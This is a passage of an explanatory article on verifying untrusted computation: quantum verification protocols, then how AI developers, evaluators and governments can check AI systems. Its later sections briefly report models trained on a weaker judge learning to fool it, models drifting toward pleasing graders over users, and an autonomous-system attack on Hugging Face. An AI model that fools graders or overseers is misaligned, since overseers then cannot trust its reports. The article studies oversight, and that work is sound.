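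If S contains the two-bit strings 00 and 01, the amplitudes of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are about 0.71, 0.71, 0 and 0, with an average m of about 0.35. The quantum prover applies an operation that changes each amplitude a into 2m − a. This turns 0.71 into 0 and 0 into 0.71, so a measurement now gives 10 or 11, both outside S. This works for every set that contains exactly half the strings, because twice the average equals the amplitude of each string in the set.

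A classical prover can do no better than name a string it hasn't seen. If there are N strings in total and it has seen k different members of S, that guess is right with probability

(N/2)/(N − k)

For 40-bit strings, a million examples leave this chance at almost exactly 50%. To raise it to two thirds, the prover would have to see a quarter of all the strings, about 275 billion. The limit holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power, because the examples don't contain the information it needs.

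Two honest quantum provers will usually return different strings, but the verifier can check each answer by looking up whether it belongs to S. The device doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right in 300 of 400 rounds, with a new set each time, its score is ten standard errors above the 200 expected from guessing.

The limit is on what a prover can learn from examples, not on how fast it can compute. A prover that can test whether a string belongs to S doesn't need a quantum computer, because half of all strings are outside S and it will find one in about two tries. When a single machine both prepares the state and answers the question, its operator needs instructions for preparing the state, and those instructions normally reveal which strings are in S. A high score then shows people who trust the operator that the hardware carried out the operations accurately. To test an operator who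 might cheat, the verifier would have to prepare the states privately and send the qubits to the prover.

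## Can a classical computer verify any quantum computation?

According to *Questioning Quantum* (Communications of the ACM, 2019), anyone can check the factors that a quantum computer finds, but few of the problems on which quantum computers should excel have answers that are so easy to check. Every problem in BQP can be reduced to asking whether a quantum circuit outputs 1 more than two thirds of the time or less than one third of the time, and the answer is a single "yes" or "no". Researchers don't believe that BQP lies inside NP, so a correct "yes" may have no short certificate, and a classical computer may need exponential time to re-derive it.

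The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a classical computer of the answer to any quantum computation, but a quantum computer probably couldn't do the prover's work. In 2004, Daniel Gottesman asked whether a prover with only a quantum computer could convince a classical computer.

### Evidence from oracles

Nobody has proved that BQP contains problems outside NP. The best evidence comes from problems about a huge table (an oracle), where the computer can look up only a small part of the table. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that a quantum computer can solve one such problem that lies outside the *polynomial hierarchy*. The hierarchy contains NP and problems whose "yes" answers have the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that passes a quick check", with any fixed number of these steps.

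Their problem is a variant of *Forrelation*, which involves two tables of signs. In a related pair, the first table lists only the signs of N random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the second lists only the signs of their Fourier transform, which mixes every number into every result. The task is to decide whether two given tables are related in this way or came from independent coin tosses. Any two entries are almost uncorrelated, so reading a modest number of them reveals very little, but a quantum computer can query all the entries in superposition and detect the connection.

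*BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that interactive proofs can't verify Forrelation either if the tables are available only through queries. No prover, however powerful, can convince an ordinary verifier of the answer. Without an oracle, though, sum-check can verify any computation in BQP. Oracle results therefore may not hold for ordinary computations, so Raz and Tal's theorem is evidence, but not proof, that BQP lies outside NP.

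The new theorem does rule out some methods. Any protocol for all of BQP with an ordinary verifier and a single prover must be non-relativising, meaning that it fails for some oracles. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) extends the result to quantum algorithms that never err. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (2026) shows that a verifier who can question several provers separately avoids the barrier, but Bouland and colleagues note that those provers seem to need more power than a quantum computer has.

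For some problems, a classical computer can verify a single quantum prover's answers without assuming any limit on a cheating prover's computing power. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Mantri, 2026) constructs one such problem, an oracle problem that lies outside the polynomial hierarchy.

The problem is defined on a tree in which each node has a secret bit string s and two tables. Entry x of the *code table* records whether s and x both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The *data table* can contain anything, and the node's value is its entry at position s. Every table entry is the value of a child node, and the oracle reveals only the values at the bottom of the tree. A quantum computer can recover each s by querying the code table in superposition.

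To prove a node's value, the prover names s. The verifier picks three random positions in the code table and works out what those entries should be. This gives three claims about smaller nodes, and the claimed data entry gives a fourth. The verifier checks all four in the same way, down to the bottom of the tree. Suppose a false claim about a smaller node passes with probability at most 1/4:

- If the prover names the right s but a false value, the claim about the data entry is false, so it passes with probability at most 1/4.
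- If the prover names a wrong s, the code table it implies differs from the real one in exactly half the entries. Each code claim then passes with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, and all three pass with probability at most (5/8)³, or about 0.244.

The limit of 1/4 therefore holds at every level of a tree of any height. Two code checks instead of three would not be enough, because (5/8)² is about 0.39, which is more than 1/4.

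Mantri designed this problem for the proof. The known protocols that cover all of BQP with efficient provers each need something more:

| Verifier's equipment | Provers | What the verifier assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary computer and a device that prepares or measures single qubits | One quantum computer | The device works and doesn't leak its settings |
| An ordinary computer | Two entangled quantum computers | The two can't communicate |
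| An ordinary computer | One quantum computer | The prover can't solve a problem called learning with errors (LWE) |

### Hiding tests among real computations

A client who can prepare single qubits can hide a computation from the machine that runs it. In *universal blind quantum computing*, which Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi developed, the client sends the prover one qubit at a time. In each qubit, the amplitudes of 0 and 1 have the same size, but the client has rotated the amplitude of 1 by a secret multiple of 45°. The prover entangles the qubits and measures each one at an angle the client specifies. To choose that angle, the client adds the secret rotation to the angle the computation needs, then randomly decides whether to add a half turn, which flips the result. The prover therefore sees only random angles and results.

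The client can then mix in test rounds that the prover can't tell apart from real ones. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) describes a simple version with one real round hidden among many tests. In each test, one qubit is a trap, and the client sets all the others to 0 or 1 so that they don't become entangled with it. The client knows the correct result for each trap and rejects if any result differs. *Composable Verification in the Circuit-Model via Magic-Blindness* (2026) points out that an ordinary computer can easily simulate test rounds, so the client doesn't need a quantum computer to know the correct results.

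For a yes-or-no question, the client can run many real rounds and take the majority answer. Suppose there are 100 real rounds and 100 tests in random order. To reverse a clear majority, the prover has to spoil about 50 real rounds, and because it can't tell real rounds from tests, it will spoil about 50 tests too. If a spoiled test shows an error half the time, about 25 tests will fail. A client who rejects if more than ten tests fail will catch this prover and still accept an honest machine with moderate noise. According to *Noise Inference by Recycling Test Rounds in Verification Protocols* (2026), the number of rounds doesn't have to grow with the size of the computation.

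The client has to send many qubits. *Computationally-secure and composable remote state preparation* (2019) reports that in the protocols that need the fewest, the number is proportional to the length of the computation. In protocols where the client measures qubits instead of preparing them, the lowest number at the time grew with the cube of the length.

*On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit* (2024) describes an experiment that mixed test rounds with real ones on a trapped-ion processor. A successful run also shows that the machine would have passed with any other computation that needs the same resources, so the protocol can serve as a benchmark. Because everything took place on one chip, the experiment is better evidence about the hardware than about how well the method would work against a dishonest provider.

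### The limits of cut-and-choose

In this method, which cryptographers call *cut-and-choose*, the client tests most of the rounds and uses the rest. It works well for yes-or-no answers because the client can take a majority vote. But a client may want a quantum state as the output, for example to use in another protocol, and it can't take a majority vote over quantum states.

*Verified delegated quantum computation requires techniques beyond cut-and-choose* (Wiesner and Pappa, 2026) proves that cut-and-choose alone can't be both secure and efficient in this case. In the paper's attack, the prover applies the same tiny rotation to one qubit in every round, including the tests. With 1,000 tests, the prover can choose a rotation that each test has at most a 1 in 2,250 chance of detecting. If the client checks the tests one by one, all of them pass at least 64% of the time, and the client then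 accepts a slightly wrong state.

Making the tests stricter doesn't solve the problem, because they would then reject honest provers more often. Add the probability of rejecting an honest prover to the error that a dishonest one can introduce unnoticed. For an average of N tests, Wiesner and Pappa proved that the sum is at least

1/(7N)

To get the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a billion, the client would need more than 140 million tests. If the output also has to be safe to use inside any larger protocol, the limit is 1/(4√N) for N tests, and the same target takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ tests. Wiesner, Chaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Why cut-and-choose quantum state verification cannot be both efficient and secure*, found a similar limit for checking states from an untrusted source. Protocols that add quantum error correction can do much better, but they need many more qubits.

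### Mahadev's protocol

Gottesman's question remained open for clients with no quantum equipment until 2018, when Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* showed how to make an untrusted quantum computer act as the client's measuring device.

The protocol begins by turning the computation into a state that the client can test. Let |ψ₀⟩ be the state of the qubits at the start and |ψₜ⟩ their state after t gates. The *history state* of a computation with T gates contains all of these at once, each labelled with the time on a clock:

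(|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T⟩|ψ_T⟩)/√(T + 1)

If the prover claims that the answer is "yes", the verifier scores the state by its *energy*, the sum of penalties for starting from the wrong state, for any step that doesn't match the gate in the circuit, and for ending in "no". The history state has a low energy if the true answer is "yes", but every state has a noticeably higher energy if it is "no", because avoiding one penalty means incurring another. Mahadev compares this to a logical formula, where an assignment of values may or may not satisfy every clause.

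The verifier can estimate the energy if each qubit is measured in one of two ways. A Z measurement is the ordinary kind, and an X measurement distinguishes a qubit with equal amplitudes from one with opposite amplitudes. But only the prover can make these measurements, and a cheating prover who knew which measurement the verifier wanted for each qubit could invent low-energy results that no single state would give.

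To prevent this, Mahadev uses pairs of functions, f₀ and f₁. In a *claw-free* pair, every output y comes from one input x₀ of f₀ and one input x₁ of f₁. These two inputs form a *claw*, and nobody can feasibly find a claw without a secret key, the *trapdoor*. In an *injective* pair, f₀ and f₁ have no outputs in common, so each output comes from only one input of one function. The prover can't tell the two types of pair apart.

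1. For each qubit, the verifier secretly decides between X and Z. It sends a claw-free pair for X or an injective pair for Z, and keeps the trapdoor.
2. The prover prepares the history state. For each qubit, it computes f₀ if the qubit is 0 and f₁ if it is 1, on a superposition of all possible inputs. It measures the output and sends the result y, which is its *commitment*. With a claw-free pair, a qubit α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ has now become α|0⟩|x₀⟩ + β|1⟩|x₁⟩. With an injective pair, measuring y has already fixed the qubit at 0 or 1.
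3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose between a test and a measurement.
4. In a test, the prover makes Z measurements of everything it has left and sends a bit b and an input x for each qubit. The verifier checks that the function f_b gives y on input x.
5. In a measurement, the prover makes X measurements instead and sends a bit c and a string d for each qubit. If the pair was injective, the verifier ignores them and uses the trapdoor to read the Z result from y. If the pair was claw-free, the verifier finds x₀ and x₁ and computes the X result

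   m = c ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁)

   where ⊕ compares bits (equal bits give 0, different bits give 1), and the dot gives 1 if both strings have a 1 in an odd number of positions.
6. The verifier uses the results of the measurement to estimate the energy, and accepts if it is low enough.

Suppose a qubit has equal amplitudes, so an X measurement should give 0, and let x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1. After the commitment, the prover holds (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. X measurements of these two qubits always agree, so c = d and the formula gives m = 0. If the amplitudes had opposite signs, c and d would always differ and m would be 1. The prover can't work out m without knowing x₀ ⊕ x₁.

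### Why the prover can't answer both ways

An honest prover can answer either question, but not both, because each set of measurements destroys the state needed for the other. A cheating prover must influence m, so it must know something about d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁). But it must also be ready to give x₀ or x₁ in case the coin toss selects a test. Mahadev proved that no efficient quantum computer can do both if *learning with errors* is hard.

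In this problem, somebody chooses a secret list of numbers s and a random table of numbers A, and publishes A together with

As + e (modulo q)

where e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient method, even for a quantum computer. In the claw-free pairs, x₀ and x₁ differ by s, so finding a claw would solve the problem. To make an injective pair, the verifier uses random numbers in place of As + e, and telling these apart is an LWE problem too.

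According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a prover that nearly always passes the test round almost never gets a false claim through the measurement round. A false claim may still pass a single run up to three quarters of the time, but repeating the protocol can make this probability negligible. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) replaces the four messages in Mahadev's protocol with a single proof after a set-up step.

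Bouland and colleagues identify two non-relativising parts of Mahadev's protocol: the hardness of LWE and the translation of a computation into an energy. The translation requires every step to be a small gate with a known description, so the protocol doesn't extend to quantum computations that consult a laboratory or a person.

A third party needs the trapdoors to check the proof, but if the client publishes them too early, the provider can forge one. *How can we trust the output of quantum cloud computers?* (Abadi, 2026) describes a way for a client to send one message, go offline and still let anyone check the result later. The client puts the key in a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes a known minimum time to solve, and checkers accept only proofs timestamped before the deadline. In a test on simulated quantum circuits, one computation took about 90 seconds, and the client created the matching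 puzzle in about 0.05 milliseconds.

### An experiment with eight ions

Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues tried a simplified version of Mahadev's protocol at the University of Innsbruck, described in *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022). The computation was a single gate on a single qubit, with an adjustable angle α. The answer was "yes" if measuring the qubit gave 0 more than 60% of the time and "no" if it gave 0 less than 10% of the time. The history state took two qubits, and the functions took three more for each of those two, so the experiment used eight trapped ions.

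The history state has an energy of sin² α, and an energy below 0.4 confirms a "yes". A perfect machine would therefore pass for angles up to about 39°, but noise raised the energy, so the real machine passed only up to about 11°. Stricker and colleagues repeated every measurement 2,000 times. When they measured the two-qubit state directly, they estimated its fidelity at 0.945 for one setting of α. Measuring it through the six extra qubits, as the protocol requires, reduced the estimate to 0.852.

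The functions had only two-bit inputs and outputs, so a dishonest prover could have found every claw by hand. The experiment shows that a quantum machine can carry out the steps, but not that the check would stop a dishonest prover from cheating. Physics World's *Can a classical computer tell if a quantum computer is telling the truth?* reports that a full, secure version would need more than 100 qubits. Andru Gheorghiu, a researcher not involved in the experiment, points out in the article that a laptop could reproduce the one-qubit computation.

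### Verifying a sample

Mahadev's test destroys the quantum state. A client who wants a yes-or-no answer no longer needs the state after verifying the answer, but a client who wants a sample does, because the sample comes from measuring the state. Taking several samples and choosing the majority doesn't help, because even an honest server's samples differ from one another.

In an earlier protocol by Chung, Lee, Lin and Wu, the prover commits to N history states. The client chooses one at random to take the sample from and tests the others. A prover that spoils a single state escapes detection if the client chooses that state for the sample, which happens with probability 1/N. Reducing this error to one in a billion would require the prover to prepare a billion states.

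Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026), in *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash*, found a way to test a state and then use it. Quantum measurements disturb a state only when their result is uncertain. A correct history state is certain to pass every check, so a measurement that reveals only "valid" or "invalid" leaves it unchanged:

1. The prover commits to a history state.
2. The client checks it many times, learning only whether it passes each check.
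3. The client has the prover measure the clock. If it shows the final time T, the rest of the state is the output of the circuit, and measuring that gives the sample.
4. If the clock shows an earlier time, the prover recovers the state, runs the gates backwards to the start, and tries again.

If a wrong state passes each check with probability at most 0.9, it passes 200 checks with probability less than one in a billion. If a state is partly right and partly wrong, each check it passes reduces the wrong part. Testing all but one of 200 states would still leave an error of about 1 in 200.

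Step 2 is the difficult part. The client needs a secret key to interpret the commitment, and a prover that learned the key could replace the state after passing a check. If the prover sent the client all its measurement results, the state would collapse. Kalai and colleagues therefore designed a joint calculation in which the client chooses some bits of the prover's state and learns only whether an odd number of them are 1. The client sends its choice in scrambled form, using claws that the prover can't find. The prover measures only one bit, so the rest of the state stays in superposition. That bit combines the answer with a random-looking bit that only the client can remove.

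An early version let the prover learn about the client's choice. Kalai and colleagues credit the AI model ChatGPT 6 with pointing this out and suggesting the fix, which was to encode both sides' inputs redundantly and add random data to the client's.

The prover must also be unable to change the state between checks, so the client helps the prover encode it under a key that only the client knows. If the prover tampers with the encoded state, a later check will almost certainly fail.

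### What the client can rely on

If the protocol finishes successfully, no efficient test, even one run on a quantum computer, can distinguish the client's string from a true sample of the circuit's output with more than a negligible advantage. This guarantee does not cover any error in the circuit itself, which may only approximate the distribution the client wants.

A dishonest prover can refuse to finish, but it can't base that choice on the result, because the measurement gives it a scrambled version of the sample that only the client can unscramble.

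The guarantee applies only to a string that the client obtains through the protocol, so a provider can't use the protocol to prove that strings it produced earlier are genuine. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Hangleiter and colleagues' theorem, which covers only verifiers who receive nothing but strings.

The client needs only an ordinary computer and never simulates the circuit, so the protocol could in principle verify samples from circuits that no supercomputer can score. The prover, however, needs a precise quantum computer that can hold the history state while it evaluates cryptographic functions in superposition and answers many rounds of questions. In the simplest version, a circuit of 1,000 steps also takes about 1,000 attempts on average before the clock shows the final time. Kalai and colleagues give a proof but no experiment, and the Innsbruck results suggest that today's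 machines are far from able to run the protocol.

The same method lets a client keep private quantum data on the provider's machine and use it in later computations. For these more general tasks, the security proof allows an error that can be made arbitrarily small but isn't automatically negligible. Kalai and colleagues were still evaluating a possible fix from ChatGPT 6 when they released the paper in October 2026.

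### How safe is the assumption?

Both Mahadev's protocol and the sampling protocol depend on LWE being hard. The main argument that it is hard involves *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Oded Regev showed in 2005 that a quantum computer with a method for solving random LWE problems could find fairly short distances in any lattice, including the most difficult ones. Mathematicians have studied that lattice problem for decades without finding an efficient method.

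Mahadev's protocol assumes that the equations are hard to solve even when the errors are smaller than q by a factor that grows faster than any power of the problem's size. This is a stronger assumption than hardness with larger errors, because smaller errors make the equations easier to solve, although the best known methods still take far too long. Other cryptographic systems make the same assumption, including some that compute on encrypted data.

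Some lattice-based systems, including the American encryption standards, use *structured* lattices, in which the numbers in A follow a pattern. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

Mahadev's protocol uses a table A whose entries are independent and random, so an attack that relies on a pattern in the entries wouldn't apply to it directly. Using structured lattices, which have such a pattern, would be an obvious way to reduce the prover's computation, but the protocol's security would then also depend on the assumption that the pattern doesn't help a dishonest prover.

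If somebody finds an efficient way to solve LWE, classical clients will no longer be able to rely on these protocols. Earlier verifications will remain sound, because a cheating prover would have needed the method during the conversation, but anyone who kept the messages from Kalai and colleagues' protocol could find out what the client had computed. Clients who can prepare or measure single qubits would not be affected, because the security of their protocols doesn't depend on LWE.

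## What can overseers of AI systems check for themselves?

An overseer of an AI system may be a regulator, an outside evaluator, a customer or a member of the developer's staff. How much any of them can check depends on what the system produces.

| Output | What the overseer needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The proof file, a proof checker, a computer, and someone who understands the statement | Anyone, once the author publishes the proof |
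| Code with tests | The code, tests that cover its intended use, and a safe machine to run them on | Whoever receives the code |
| Evaluation score | The same model, questions, prompts, settings and grading method, and enough computing power | The developer, and in part anyone who can buy access to the model |
| Scientific claim | A sample or the instructions for making one, a laboratory, specialists and time | Laboratories in that field |
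| Advice that rests on judgement | The facts of the case and an independent expert | The client, if the client can find and pay such an expert |

Checking a formal proof requires the least access to the AI system. Anyone with the proof files can check a Lean proof without seeing the weights or prompts of the model that wrote it.

Tests of code give weaker evidence, since they cover only some inputs. A program that sorts lists can pass a thousand tests and still fail on an empty list. If the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

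A buyer who doubts an AI-designed drug candidate can repeat a short laboratory test, but checking a claim that the drug is safe to take for ten years takes ten years. An employer who doubts an assessment of someone's fitness for work can ask a second physician, but if the two disagree, the employer still doesn't know who is right. Asking a second AI model provides less assurance than it seems to, because models share many of their errors.

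### Repeating an evaluation

Developers rely on evaluations when they argue that a model is safe to release. An evaluation grades the model on a set of tasks, but the score also depends on the instructions, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets. Suppose a model solves each task with probability 0.6. With one attempt per task, it scores about 60%. With three independent attempts, of which the evaluator counts the best, it scores about 94%, because 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. An outsider who reruns the evaluation without knowing which rule the developer used can't tell whether a different score casts doubt on the reported one.

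Chance also affects the result. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, so two honestly conducted runs can easily differ by three points.

Customers can ask a released model the same questions, but they usually can't read its raw *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. They can't test a model that the developer uses only internally. They also can't be sure that the model answering them is the one the developer tested.

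A succinct proof could settle that last doubt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of an ordinary reply. Proving an evaluation that costs $1,000 to run would therefore cost $70,000 to $95,000.

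### What METR saw at Anthropic

An AI company can let outsiders work inside it, as an alternative to having them repeat its evaluations from outside. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Some researchers fear that AI systems will soon build more powerful successors without human help, too fast for anyone to control the risks.

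Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

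| Analysis | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

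The overall judgement also drew on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently, but only people to whom Anthropic gives access can re-analyse it.

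Anthropic also influenced what METR could examine. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Even so, access allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave an estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public report could not have known how close to 2 the private estimate was. METR calculated from the private figures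 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A reviewer can also find a weak argument without repeating any measurement. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made the answers poor evidence about risk.

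### Why developers keep evidence secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for confidentiality. Some information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But readers can't judge how much of the redacted material would have had that effect.

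Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described the harm done by such secrecy in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, and that scientists outside the industry can't help set standards without knowing what companies do. Published evidence also lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

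Cotra's example of good practice is METR's report on an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its methods and enough evidence for readers to draw their own conclusions, but it did not publish its prompts or code, so readers could not rerun the analysis. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

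### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will take part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, at least one of them internal, and read raw chains of thought. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also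 tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects the assessments to go deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

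Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people would spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They planned to look at training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the project's scope. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research as saying OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

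### Rerunning records in a sealed facility

Rival governments that agreed to limit AI development would have even less reason to trust each other. They might agree, for example, to use only models that had passed certain safety tests. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models or its users' data.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check such rules. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Here the prover is the country that operates the data centre, and the verifier is the other country:

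1. Simple devices called *network taps* copy the data that passes through the cables of the AI servers. They can't be reprogrammed.
2. The verifier receives only signed hashes of these records. The prover keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to enter the matching records into a sealed facility with no connection to the outside.
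4. Computers in the facility check each record against its hash and repeat the computation to see whether it explains the recorded data.
5. The facility releases only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the workload followed the rules.

The hashes commit the prover to its records, as they do when a training run is replayed. Either side could rig the computers in the sealed facility, as with the information barrier for warheads. Cankaya proposes that neither country should have to trust a chip made by the other. Several devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes and compare them, and guards and sensors would protect the equipment.

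Random checks work well here because a country that breaks an agreement wants to keep it secret, and one discovery is enough to expose it. Suppose a forbidden project needs 10,000 workloads, and the verifier checks one workload in 1,000 at random. If checking a forbidden workload always reveals the violation, the chance of missing all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. The system would be much better at detecting a large project than a single forbidden use of a permitted model.

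False alarms could be harder to handle. A software bug or a random fault in a chip might cause a mismatch. At a million checks a day, even one innocent mismatch per million checks would raise a false alarm every day on average. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure typical false alarms in advance and agree on further steps for investigating whether a mismatch came from error or bad faith. The draft doesn't specify those steps.

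Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. These are goals rather than estimates, because nobody has built the complete system. Under the draft's plan, critics would look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory, although the draft links to a first test of a component that wipes memory.

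Succinct proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. Proving every reply would take far too much computation at FlashProve's overhead, but proving one randomly chosen reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total. Training would need a separate kind of proof.

### Six ways to verify an agreement

Recomputation can check only the workloads on record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a verifier must also confirm that the declared workloads account for all the computing power in known data centres, and that nobody is hiding others. They describe six approaches, each of which could in principle cover all of this without the others:

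| Approach | What already exists | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which log what the chips do | Some versions are common | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Suitable taps may exist, but may have to be designed | Confirming from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared work |
| Sensors, such as power meters, combined with partial reruns | Suitable sensors may exist, but may have to be designed | Estimating how much power an honest workload should use |
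| Programmes for whistleblowers | Precedents, nearly ready to use | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Precedents | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Established agencies | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors could work with existing chips. Both would need small, physically protected groups of computers that each side trusts to analyse the data. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of the computing power the sensors indicate, the prover has to explain the rest.

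Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified. But they expect states could get around the technical approaches until engineers make substantial progress. The approaches that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner. Besides costing money, verification could expose secrets, slow innovation, or concentrate power in whoever controls the inspections. The proposals therefore cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement.

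### Does oversight drift towards what is easy to check?

If people reward a model only for what they can check, the rest of its work may get worse. Suppose a model writes a report with ten claims, and a grader can check seven. Training that rewards the model for those seven does not encourage accuracy in the other three, and may encourage the model to make them sound convincing.

Experiments support part of this worry. In Kenton and colleagues' work on debate, a model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge while its accuracy fell. Apollo Research reports from earlier joint work with OpenAI that, as reward training continues, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' requests or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. This is evidence that the drift can happen, but not of how large it is in the models people use, and evaluations may not reveal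 its size either. Cotra writes that companies publish scores on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but that it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

Oversight can also drift towards what is easiest to measure or verify. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure, and METR is unsure how far it applies to wider abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the public report centres on the benchmark index because this was the case METR was allowed to make, and that the redacted evidence is stronger. Cankaya expects the rules that countries consider for international agreements to depend largely on what they can verify. Baker and colleagues caution that following such a rule may not remove the danger. For instance,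 inspectors may be able to confirm that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations to train a model, but still not know whether the model is safe.

Better methods can make more tasks checkable. Lean did this for very long proofs, and debate and signed laboratory results could do it for some work that depends on people or experiments. These methods help only where somebody can say what a correct result would look like, which is often hard with advice.

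Overseers can also collect evidence before they decide what to look for. Cankaya's network taps would record every workload in enough detail for inspectors to apply new rules without new hardware. If a country had trained its models to pass today's tests, inspectors could then run different tests on the same records.

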